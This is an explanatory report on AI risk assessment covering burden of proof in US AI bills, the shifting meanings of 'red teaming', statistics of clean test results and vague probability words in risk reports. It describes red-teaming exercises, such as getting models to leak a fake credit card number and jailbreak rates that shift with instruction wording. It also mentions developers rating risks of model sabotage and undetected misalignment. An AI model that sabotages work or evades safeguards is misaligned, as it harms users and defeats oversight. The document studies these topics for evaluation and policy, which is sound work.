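| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Left open: risk must be "judged to be acceptable" |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | Developers, with a safety margin |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers; the law defines severity only |
| New York and Illinois laws | Take effect in January 2027 | Developers, in published frameworks |
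| White House accord | Voluntary; standards due by 31 January 2027 | Left open so far |
| Bills in Congress | None has passed | Officials could block dangerous models |

### Who has to prove it

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for certain harms to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

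Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Calvin called this an enormously high bar, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The company has said it will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

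These proposals differ partly in who must prove what, and when the evidence is as weak as METR found, that can decide the outcome. Suppose the best estimate of a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 per cent, but the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.01 to 5 per cent. If officials had to show a court that disaster was imminent, they would almost certainly lose, and the company could release the model. If the developer instead had to show that the chance was below 0.1 per cent, it would fail and could not release the model. A legislature that assigns the burden of proof therefore decides who bears the risk while the evidence remains poor, even if the law contains no numerical limit.

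## What do people mean by "red teaming"?

Red teaming broadly means testing a plan or system by acting as an opponent would. A developer that has to prove its model is safe enough will probably cite red teaming, but people use the term for very different activities. For example, hired professionals may try to break into a company's offices and computers, or a program may send thousands of questions to a chatbot and count the offensive replies.

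### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation used the same colours in simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

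A military red team tests a plan. If a general intends to bring all the supplies over one bridge, the red team may point out that the enemy would destroy it. The team's members are officers or analysts who work by argument and simulation, and they don't always play an enemy. After Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973, it set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. The US Army later taught officers to do the same at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas.

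In the 1980s the US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security, where independent evaluators posed as attackers to test classified systems. The target was now a working organisation, including its computers, buildings and staff, and the attacks were real. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a red team that deliberately attacks its own organisation, with some limits to prevent lasting damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *red team* adds that the exercise should demonstrate "what works for the defenders", known as the blue team. A red team can therefore find a way into the organisation or show that the defenders failed to notice an attack.

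The 2018 report proposed extending this practice to AI, but the term's usual meaning soon changed. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red-teaming competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that year that the tasks included getting a model to reveal a fake credit card number or confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem. Participants typed requests to the models, and no blue team was trying to catch them.

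| | Military planning | Computer security | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A plan and its assumptions | An organisation's computers, buildings and staff | Usually a model, sometimes a whole product |
| Testers | Officers and analysts | Security professionals | Experts, paid members of the public, volunteers or other AI models |
| Permitted methods | Argument and simulation | Real attacks within agreed limits | Mostly written requests |
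| A finding | A flaw in the plan | A way in, or an attack the defenders miss | A harmful or unwanted reply |

The measure of success changed too. A security team can show that a system is vulnerable by breaking in once. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, describes the main aim of AI red teaming as coverage, meaning a full view of the harms a model could cause.

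Testers who aim for coverage need to decide what counts as harm. Feffer and colleagues found in their 2024 survey of 104 research papers that 69 dealt only with harms that people define or rank differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that the survey treats as unacceptable to everyone, such as leaks of private information. Two people who read the same violent story from a chatbot may disagree about whether anything went wrong, whereas two security engineers will usually agree on whether someone got into a network.

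### The definitions now in use

NIST's glossary has a separate entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which it defines as a methodical search for an AI system's weaknesses, "often in a controlled environment" and together with its developers. The entry does not mention an adversary. By contrast, the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines a red team exercise as a simulated attack "reflecting real-world conditions".

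NIST's wording for AI matches the first sentence of a definition in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order added that dedicated teams usually do the work with "adversarial methods", and listed possible findings, from discriminatory outputs to unforeseen behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the first sentence remains in the glossary. Read literally, that sentence would cover a developer's own staff methodically checking whether a model can add numbers.

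*AI Red Teaming* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the practice as a "third-party" evaluation of safety and security, so a developer's internal team could meet the executive order's definition but not CISA's. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the company's work on its own products and emphasizes realistic attacks against a complete system.

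| Source | What testers examine | Malicious or ordinary use | Who tests | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, security entry | An organisation's defences | Malicious | An authorised group of people | Emulated attacks in working conditions |
| Executive order, 2023 | An AI system | Mainly malicious, but any undesirable behaviour counts | Usually dedicated teams, often with the developer | Structured testing |
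| NIST, AI entry | An AI system | Not specified | Not specified, but often with the developer | Structured testing |
| CISA | An AI system | Not specified | Outsiders | A branch of software testing |
| Microsoft | A complete product | Mainly malicious | Microsoft's own team | Realistic attacks that go beyond standard tests of the model |
| Majumdar and colleagues | A whole project, from first idea to retirement | Both | People from several professions | Open questioning |

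The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has acknowledged "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes this remark in a discussion of automated testing, which blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarks, the fixed sets of tests given to every model. People now use "red teaming" both for a program that sends the same list of requests to each model and for a person who invents each request in response to the last reply. The program produces scores that are easy to compare, but it will miss any problem the list doesn't cover. The person may find that problem, but can't easily repeat the same test on another model.

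AI companies still use the term in its older sense too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) uses "red-teaming" for attacks on a laboratory's own defences, which test whether a hostile government could steal its models or sabotage its work. It reports that no shared standard exists for exercises that imitate the most capable attackers. A company could truthfully say it had completed its red teaming in either the older or the newer sense.

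Practitioners also mean different things by the term. In the interview study *Organization Matters* (2025), one tester at an outsourcing firm described simulating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems. Another participant compared the work to that of moderators who remove offensive posts from websites.

### How practice varies

The 2024 survey also examined six exercises, most of them by companies testing models such as GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. Members of the public typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. Testers with little time sometimes returned to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder problems may have gone untested. Evaluators of Microsoft's Bing Chat called some of their early work red teaming, though it was mainly an open-ended exploration of what the model could do.

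CSET (2025) reports similar confusion at a workshop it held in December 2024 for people from universities, government and companies. Participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some researchers and testers dispute this. Participants also said that no best practices existed. CSET found that the line between red teaming and *capability elicitation* (testing what a model can do) was particularly unclear.

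That distinction matters for the companies' safety frameworks. Testers need to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by what it can do when it complies, and judge its safeguards by whether it refuses. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have the ability to fulfill them, so a report of successful "red teaming" could mean that the model is weak or that its safeguards are strong. If someone later gets around the safeguards, only the weak model will still be harmless.

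*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that the instructions given to testers varied in thirteen ways. They ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some defined harm in detail while others left the definition to the tester. Two exercises that supposedly test for the same harm in the same system may therefore have almost nothing in common.

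The researchers then tested whether wording affects results. They took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI model wrote 100 requests from each version and sent them to five other models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. The rest of the procedure stayed the same.

The attacking model succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad kind of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. It also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Examples in the instructions were associated with more successes, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. Since all the versions came from five originals, some of these effects may reflect other differences between the originals. Human testers might also respond differently. But the results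 suggest that a developer could report fewer successful attacks by rewording the instructions, without making the model any safer. Feffer and colleagues call results "uninterpretable" if nobody publishes the instructions that produced them.

### Does a young practice need a loose word?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers borrowed techniques from safety and security engineering without the processes around them. A red team exercise in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs and updating the model later.

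Khlaaf also distinguishes security, which protects a system from the world around it, from safety, which protects the world from the system. Checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice is mostly a matter of safety. Khlaaf would call this "boundary" or "stress" testing, engineers' terms for trying unusual inputs to see how a system fails. The objection to "red teaming" is that a term from an established discipline implies that discipline's rigour, and so may give people "a false sense of assurance".

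*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for Khlaaf's argument. It compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, the preparation before an exercise, though the researchers may have done this work and left it out because it was routine. The security papers, in turn, reported no attacks on AI components. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge, since real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI.

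The main reply is that a new practice needs room to develop. CSET considers some ambiguity natural while AI red teaming is still developing, because cybersecurity terms don't fit AI perfectly. It is fairly clear what it means to break into a network, but people disagree about what it means to "break" a model. Others go further and argue that a cybersecurity framework would impose the wrong structure during a period of rapid change, a view summarised by Sinha and colleagues. For example, a chatbot may worsen a lonely user's depression even though nobody has attacked it. A psychologist is more likely than a hacker to notice this, and a strict security definition might have kept psychologists off the team. The 2024 survey likewise accepts red teaming as a "big-tent idea" that covers many kinds of testing.

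Majumdar and colleagues share some of Khlaaf's concerns, but they draw on an older, military idea of red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking. They think cybersecurity had already narrowed it to a contest between attackers and defenders. Their version starts before anyone has built anything, when the team can still ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and continues through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. The team could therefore recommend not building the system, which someone testing a finished model can hardly do. Khlaaf starts from the security exercise instead, so appealing to the original meaning of red teaming can't settle the dispute.

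A loose term is useful for naming a field but causes trouble in a rule or a safety report. In 2023 CSET warned that a legal requirement for red teaming would be "wide open for interpretation" without a common definition. One company could comply by having specialists work for six months, and another by having its staff type rude questions for an afternoon. The term could stay loose if each report described exactly what the testers did.

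ISO/IEC is preparing an international definition. In April 2025 it registered a project on red teaming for AI, whose planned contents begin with definitions and terminology (ISO/IEC, 2025). A related ISO/IEC draft, on assessing the quality of systems that answer in text, covers safety and includes red teaming among its methods. *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*, an article in the trade magazine SmartCitiesWorld, described the red teaming in that draft as the work of "ethical hackers" who simulate cyberattacks, so its readers could easily have expected a standard about network security.

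### One sentence and four readers

Suppose a developer reports that "the model was red teamed and no serious problems were found". For this exercise, the developer hired 40 people without special training. Each spent an hour in the model's chat window and sent 13 requests, trying to get it to produce abuse or advice on crime. The developer's staff read all 520 replies and judged none seriously harmful.

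Nobody in this exercise attacked the company's computers, so the result is no evidence about whether a spy could copy the model. A security engineer may misread the sentence and picture professionals trying to steal the model or its users' data while the company's defenders try to stop them.

The 40 testers had no training in biology, but a biologist may assume that specialists checked whether the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, because some well-known exercises have looked for that. Even if a tester had asked about pathogens, neither the tester nor the staff could have reliably judged whether the answer was useful, so they might have found no serious problem because they couldn't recognise one.

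The developer chose the testers, wrote their instructions and decided what counted as "serious", perhaps after reading the model's replies. A regulator may wrongly infer that independent testers compared the model with a standard. The regulator may also have in mind a particular danger that requests for insults and shoplifting tips don't test for, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, which is one part of California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

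The customer is a pharmacy chain that wants the model to answer questions on its website, and its managers take the sentence to mean that the product is safe to use. Visitors to the website will mostly ask honest questions about doses, and a wrong answer could injure them. The pharmacy will also connect the model to its stock lists and patient records. CSET points out that testing a model alone cannot reveal failures that arise when it works with other services.

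The sentence alone supports only the claim that somebody did something they call red teaming and found nothing they call serious. The details add that the model withstood 40 untrained people for an hour each, which is some evidence that a bored teenager won't easily get it to produce abuse.

### Why finding no failure differs from showing safety

A single harmful reply proves that a model can produce them, but even 520 harmless replies don't rule them out. CSET says that people often treat red teaming as a guarantee when it is only an indicator, and that it currently cannot provide "any quantifiable results" about a model's risks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is more optimistic and calculates how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful replies.

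If the true rate of harmful replies is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with the 300 failure-free trials earlier. The table gives this chance for tests of three sizes.

| True rate of harmful replies | 520 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
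| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 37% |

If none of 520 requests gets a harmful reply, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. This is good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000, at which a model that received 10 million such requests a day would still give 100 harmful replies daily. An upper limit of 1 in 174 may be low enough for rude language, but it is far too high for help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

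Even this limit assumes that the 520 requests were independent. A tester who adjusts each request based on the last reply is making one long attempt, which Kaur would count as a single trial. The exercise then has 40 trials instead of 520. The same calculation for 40 clean trials gives an upper limit of 7.2 per cent, so if 1,000 similar people each tried for an hour, as many as 72 might succeed.

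Reports don't always make clear which unit they count. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic collected five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted prompts in the result, so readers cannot work out what share of the replies was harmful, even though replies are what users receive.

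A clean result also depends on how well the exercise separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose that a red team would find a serious failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones. If the chance that a model is unsafe starts at 50 per cent, a clean result lowers it to 10 per cent:

0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

Now suppose that a different team finds failures in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, perhaps because it counts trivial faults as serious. A clean result from this team lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only to 40 per cent. Both teams find failures in the same share of unsafe models, so that rate alone is not enough to judge how much a clean result lowers the chance. A developer could estimate the rate by running the exercise on a model known to be dangerous, but according to Kaur almost none publish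 the outcome.

These calculations apply only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of test prompts with 9,089 real questions from users and found the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The test prompts may still resemble what determined attackers would type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. If the model passes a test made up of attempts to misuse it, that gives the pharmacy no upper limit on how often the model will get a dose wrong.

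Finding failures doesn't settle whether a model is safe enough either. All six exercises in the 2024 survey found problematic or risky behaviour, sometimes missed by more systematic tests, yet none led the developer to withhold the model. Going ahead may have been reasonable, since developers could try to fix the faults and might accept some that remained. But the developers had no standard way to report improvements, and Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the fixes were sufficient.

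## How do vague words for risk mislead their readers?

Two readers can understand a word like "likely" or "safe" differently for years without noticing, because few people would ask what such an ordinary word means. A careful reader might ask about "red teaming", which looks like jargon.

### How likely is a "serious possibility"?

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior planner at the State Department asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers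 ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

The board's own confusion worried Kent more than the planner's misreading. Its members had gone over the text together and agreed on the wording, but one thought an attack improbable and another thought it very probable. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the members had been misunderstanding one another for months.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave five phrases fixed meanings. "Probable", for example, meant a chance of about 63 to 87 per cent, and "probably not" meant 20 to 40 per cent. They had started with eleven phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Other specialists already had their own definitions. Interpreters of aerial photographs used "possible" to mean roughly what Kent meant by "probable". A survey that David Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*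 found general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that fixed definitions would give language a false precision. Kent admitted that they had one strong argument, that many readers are "poets" too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

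### Do numbers beside the words help?

Experiments on climate reports have tested that argument. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, publishes a table like Kent's. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated what probability the report's authors meant, and gave the lowest and highest probabilities that would fit.

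One group had no guidance, and another could look at the panel's table whenever they liked. The other two saw a range of numbers beside each term in the sentence. One saw the panel's own range and the other saw a narrower one.

| Term | The panel's meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
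| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Access to the table helped only a little. Numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of estimates outside the panel's limits from 53 to 41 per cent. The wording of the sentences may partly explain why so many estimates were still outside the limits. The researchers had reworded some of the panel's statements to get enough examples of the negative terms, and three became double negatives, such as a claim that heat waves were "very unlikely" not to become more frequent.

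*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports the same pattern in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, and putting numbers beside the words brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning. Budescu also blames the panel's definitions, because people ordinarily use "very likely" and "very unlikely" for much wider ranges than the panel does.

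*Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) found that people's interpretations of words for probability were associated with their ideology and their views on climate change, but that the benefit of adding numbers was not. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites research in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. An "unlikely" catastrophe may therefore sound more probable than an "unlikely" inconvenience, even if the writer meant 10 per cent in both cases.

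### Words for probability in AI risk reports

AI developers also rate risks in words. In the summary of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", without giving probabilities for either. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, although it thought the report's evidence did not establish this. But if one meant 1 in 100,000 and the other meant 1 in 1,000, their estimates differed a hundredfold, and neither could tell this from the wording, just as Kent's board could not.

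A broad category can also hide a change in risk. In another assessment, Anthropic rated a model's overall risk "very low", but "higher than" before. Suppose "very low" covers everything below 1 in 1,000. The risk could rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 2,000, a 500-fold increase, and keep the same label. If it then slightly more than doubled, the label would change to "low", and readers would probably notice only the second increase, which is proportionally much smaller.

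Sometimes a company also changes what it is rating. Anthropic's February category of sabotage included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. According to Mowshowitz, the corresponding category in August excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. The rating rose from "very low" to "low" even though the August category covered fewer kinds of failure, so the increase might have been larger under the February definition.

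Vague words can make it hard to tell whether two parties disagree. Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's August claim that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from widespread, undetected misalignment, but conceded that "somewhat likely" is "not that likely". The two nearly agree if Anthropic meant 40 per cent and Mowshowitz would say 30.

Small differences like this grow when an argument combines several judgements. Anthropic rates such misalignment "very unlikely". If that means 1 per cent, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 per cent chance that the safeguards work, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 per cent. A reader who takes the same words to mean 10 and 40 per cent gets 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent, which is 15 times higher.

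A risk statement can be vague about the event as well as its probability. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about what counts as a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents. The word "catastrophic" causes the same difficulty in AI. Anthropic uses it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and states that it is not following any legal definition. Under California's law, a single incident that kills 51 people is enough to count as catastrophic. A Californian official who reads that catastrophic risk is "very low" could wrongly conclude that such an incident is very improbable.

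Some readers will ask an AI model to explain a risk report. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but on average they gave "possible" a value of about 51, compared with about 37 in earlier studies of people. People also disagree with each other, and some take "possible" to mean a chance near zero while others take it to mean a chance near 50 per cent. If an author uses "possible" for a remote danger, a model may therefore present the chance as about 50 per cent. However, the study tested the expressions without context, and a full report would give a model more clues.

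### One word, two technical meanings

Official definitions don't always help, because professions define the same word differently. ISO 31000 defines *risk* as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which Ziosi and colleagues note includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

Suppose a company expects faults in its medical chatbot to injure ten people and lead to $20 million in compensation claims. It buys insurance to cover the claims in full. A finance director who follows ISO 31000 can truthfully report that the company has "treated" the risk, because that standard counts passing a risk to someone else as a treatment. A safety engineer may read this and expect fewer injuries, but the expected number is still ten. Ziosi and colleagues write "mitigation" instead of "treatment" to make clear they mean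 only measures that reduce harm. The director's and engineer's definitions differ less if the company makes public safety one of its objectives, since the injuries then count under both.

*Threat modelling* can refer to threats to a system or threats from it. In computer security, it means working out who might attack a system and how. AI developers often use "threat model" for the ways their own system could endanger the world. Anthropic, for instance, uses it for the main ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe.

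A regulator who asks a developer for its threat modelling might therefore receive a thorough study of how spies could steal the model, with nothing on how a paying customer could use it to make a weapon. Both could believe the developer had done what the regulator asked. The two dangers also overlap, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards and use it to make the same weapon. A developer that studied only one would miss part of the other.

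*Safety* is the most troublesome of the three words. Safety engineers, like Khlaaf, use it to mean protecting the world from a system. Some AI researchers use it to mean *alignment*, or making a system's goals and behaviour match human intentions and values. Khlaaf argues that this confuses safety with an ordinary design requirement, because a system can do exactly what its designers want and still hurt someone.

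Suppose the managers of a chemical works ask an AI system to cut maintenance costs by a fifth. It does this as they intended, by inspecting the pipes less often, and the chance of a leak doubles. An AI researcher who checks only whether the system followed its instructions could call it safe, but a safety engineer would not. If the system instead ignored its instructions and inspected the pipes twice as often, it would fail to do what its managers wanted but make the neighbours safer.

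An alignment researcher could reply that a well-aligned system would care about the neighbours as well as the managers. Khlaaf answers that good intentions don't remove the need for a risk assessment, since complex systems cause harms that nobody foresaw. Khlaaf also objects that alignment depends on subjective values. This is a weaker argument for the engineers' definition, because deciding which harms to prevent and how much risk to tolerate involves values too.

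### Turning words into priorities

Many organisations use a *risk matrix* to decide which risks to deal with first. One side of this table lists levels of probability, the other lists levels of severity, and the cell where a risk's two levels meet gives its priority. MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard that Khlaaf recommends as a basis for AI risk assessment, includes one.

In his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that these tables can give very different risks the same rating, and can even give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Both problems occur in a simple matrix whose two scales run from 0 to 1 and are each divided at 0.5.

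| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 or above | Medium | High |
| Probability below 0.5 | Low | Medium |

One risk has a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95. It falls just short of the line for probability, so its priority is medium. Another has a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.55, which puts it just over both lines, so its priority is high. But the expected losses are in the opposite order:

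0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43

0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30

An organisation that deals with "high" risks first would start with the one that has the smaller expected loss. It is also reasonable to give extra weight to disasters, as many people want to, and the matrix's ranking is even worse by that standard because it puts the more severe risk lower.

The matrix does the most harm when the more probable risks are also the less severe ones, a common pattern in practice. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Suppose that each risk on a company's list has a probability and a severity that add up to 0.75. The matrix gives low priority to a risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35, whose expected loss is 0.14, and medium priority to one with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65, whose expected loss is only 0.065. Every "low" risk on this list has a larger expected loss than every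 "medium" one, so the company would do better by ranking the risks at random.

More levels would make these errors smaller, but similar risks on either side of a line would still get different ratings. The company would also need better evidence to choose between the levels, which was Kent's reason for giving up his eleven phrases. If it knew the probabilities and severities accurately, it could multiply them and wouldn't need the matrix.

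One argument for risk matrices is that a team usually has little data but can still complete a matrix in an afternoon. The discussion may be worth more than the result. When an engineer calls a leak "unlikely" and a maintenance worker calls it "likely", someone will ask why, and the team may learn that a valve has been sticking for months. The exact boundaries between categories hardly matter for this purpose.

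This defence works best when people choose different cells. If the engineer and the worker both say "unlikely", but the engineer means 1 in 1,000 and the worker means 1 in 5, neither has a reason to ask what the other means. The defence also applies only to those who took part in the discussion. A director who later sees only a table of red and green cells may use the ratings to divide up the budget without knowing what was discussed.

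### What vagueness is good for

People sometimes choose a vague word on purpose because they could not agree on a precise one. Budescu and colleagues observe that words for probability help climate report writers bridge their disagreements. But the researchers suspect that readers' interpretations often vary more than the writers' opinions do, which would make the words vaguer than they need to be.

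Vagueness can be even more useful in an agreement. Suppose a government and an AI company are negotiating a limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The government won't accept a limit above 1 in 10,000, and the company won't accept one below 1 in 1,000. No number satisfies both, but both can sign a promise to keep the risk "acceptable". If the agreement also gives the government the right to inspect the company's models, the public gains something it wouldn't have had if the talks had failed. The 16 companies that promised in Seoul to set thresholds for "intolerable" risks might likewise have refused to sign a text with a number in it.

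Waiting can also be reasonable when nobody yet knows enough to choose a number. Anthropic says it keeps its recommendations to the AI industry flexible because it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It admits that developers may therefore differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

The problem appears when someone has to apply the text. Both sides will call a risk of 1 in 100,000 acceptable and a risk of 1 in 100 unacceptable. But if inspectors estimate the risk at 1 in 3,000, the company will say that it has kept its promise and the government will say that it has not. Because "acceptable" is consistent with both readings, the decision passes to whoever has the power to interpret the text. If that is the company, the government has in effect agreed to the company's limit of 1 in 1,000. If it is a court, the judges may have to set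 the limit that the negotiators could not agree on, perhaps after the company has already released the model.

Members of the public may also have supported the agreement because they thought "acceptable" meant a risk much lower than 1 in 1,000. The government could have avoided this misunderstanding by insisting on a number, but it might then have had no agreement and no inspectors to estimate the risk.

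## What would a shared vocabulary for risk assessment need to contain?

Even if the government had insisted on a number, it could still have disagreed with the company about what the number meant. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year leaves open whether it applies to each model or to all the company's models together, whether a catastrophe means 50 deaths or 50 million, and whether the estimate may assume that every safeguard works.

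Specialists have found it hard to agree even on basic definitions. Stan Kaplan, who helped to define risk as a set of triplets, described one attempt in a 1996 talk quoted in the textbook chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis*. The newly formed Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that authors use their own definitions and explain them clearly. A later committee wrote the society's current glossary (Society for Risk Analysis, 2018). It considered a single unified set of definitions "not realistic" and listed seven definitions of risk.

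The first committee's advice is a useful starting point. People who use different words can still understand each other if every claim about risk includes the facts a reader needs to check or dispute it. A shared vocabulary would then be a list of those facts and the defined terms and scales needed to state them.

### What a reader needs to know

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI model to answer questions about doses, and the developer tells the chain's managers that "the model was red teamed and the risk is low". The managers would need 13 pieces of information to judge this claim.

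| The claim should state | What can go wrong if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| System and version | The developer tests one version and sells another |
| Conditions of use | Tests with adults' questions reassure parents who ask about babies |
| Hazard and scenario | Tests for insults seem to cover overdoses |
| Who may be harmed | A small average risk hides a large one for elderly customers |
| Severity scale | "Harm" could mean an upset stomach or a death |
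| Probability, with its period and unit | One error in 10,000 answers sounds rare, but 2 million answers a year would contain 200 |
| Baseline | Readers mistake a small increase for a small total |
| Safeguards assumed | Someone switches off a filter, and the old estimate stays in use |
| Evidence | An afternoon of testing looks the same as six months |
| Confidence | A guess looks like a measurement |
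| Acceptance criterion | Nobody can tell what estimate would have been too high |
| Who set the criterion and who decides | The seller may have chosen the standard for its own product |
| Expiry date | People rely on the claim after the product or its users have changed |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that covers several of these items: how many countable harms occur in a stated period among a stated group with a stated exposure? The researchers applied it to conversations in which Americans sought support from AI systems about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted as a harm any conversation in which the system encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

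A public database of AI incidents contained two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. But some of the 2025 reports each described many conversations, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Neither increase shows that the systems became more dangerous, because reporting and use may also have grown. For example, if harm doubles while use triples, harm per use falls by a third.

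A vocabulary also needs a way to say that nobody knows, because analysts will guess if a form requires a number in every box. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

The entry for evidence should record who the testers were, what access they had, how hard they tried and what they left untested. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will. If each attempt at a dangerous task has a 2 per cent chance of success, a tester who tries once will probably see the model fail, but a user who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

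### Where the system is meant to work

Engineers who build driverless cars state a car's conditions of use as its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they designed it to work properly. If that domain is motorways in clear weather, a good record there is little evidence about how the car would perform on city streets in snow, and its designers don't claim otherwise.

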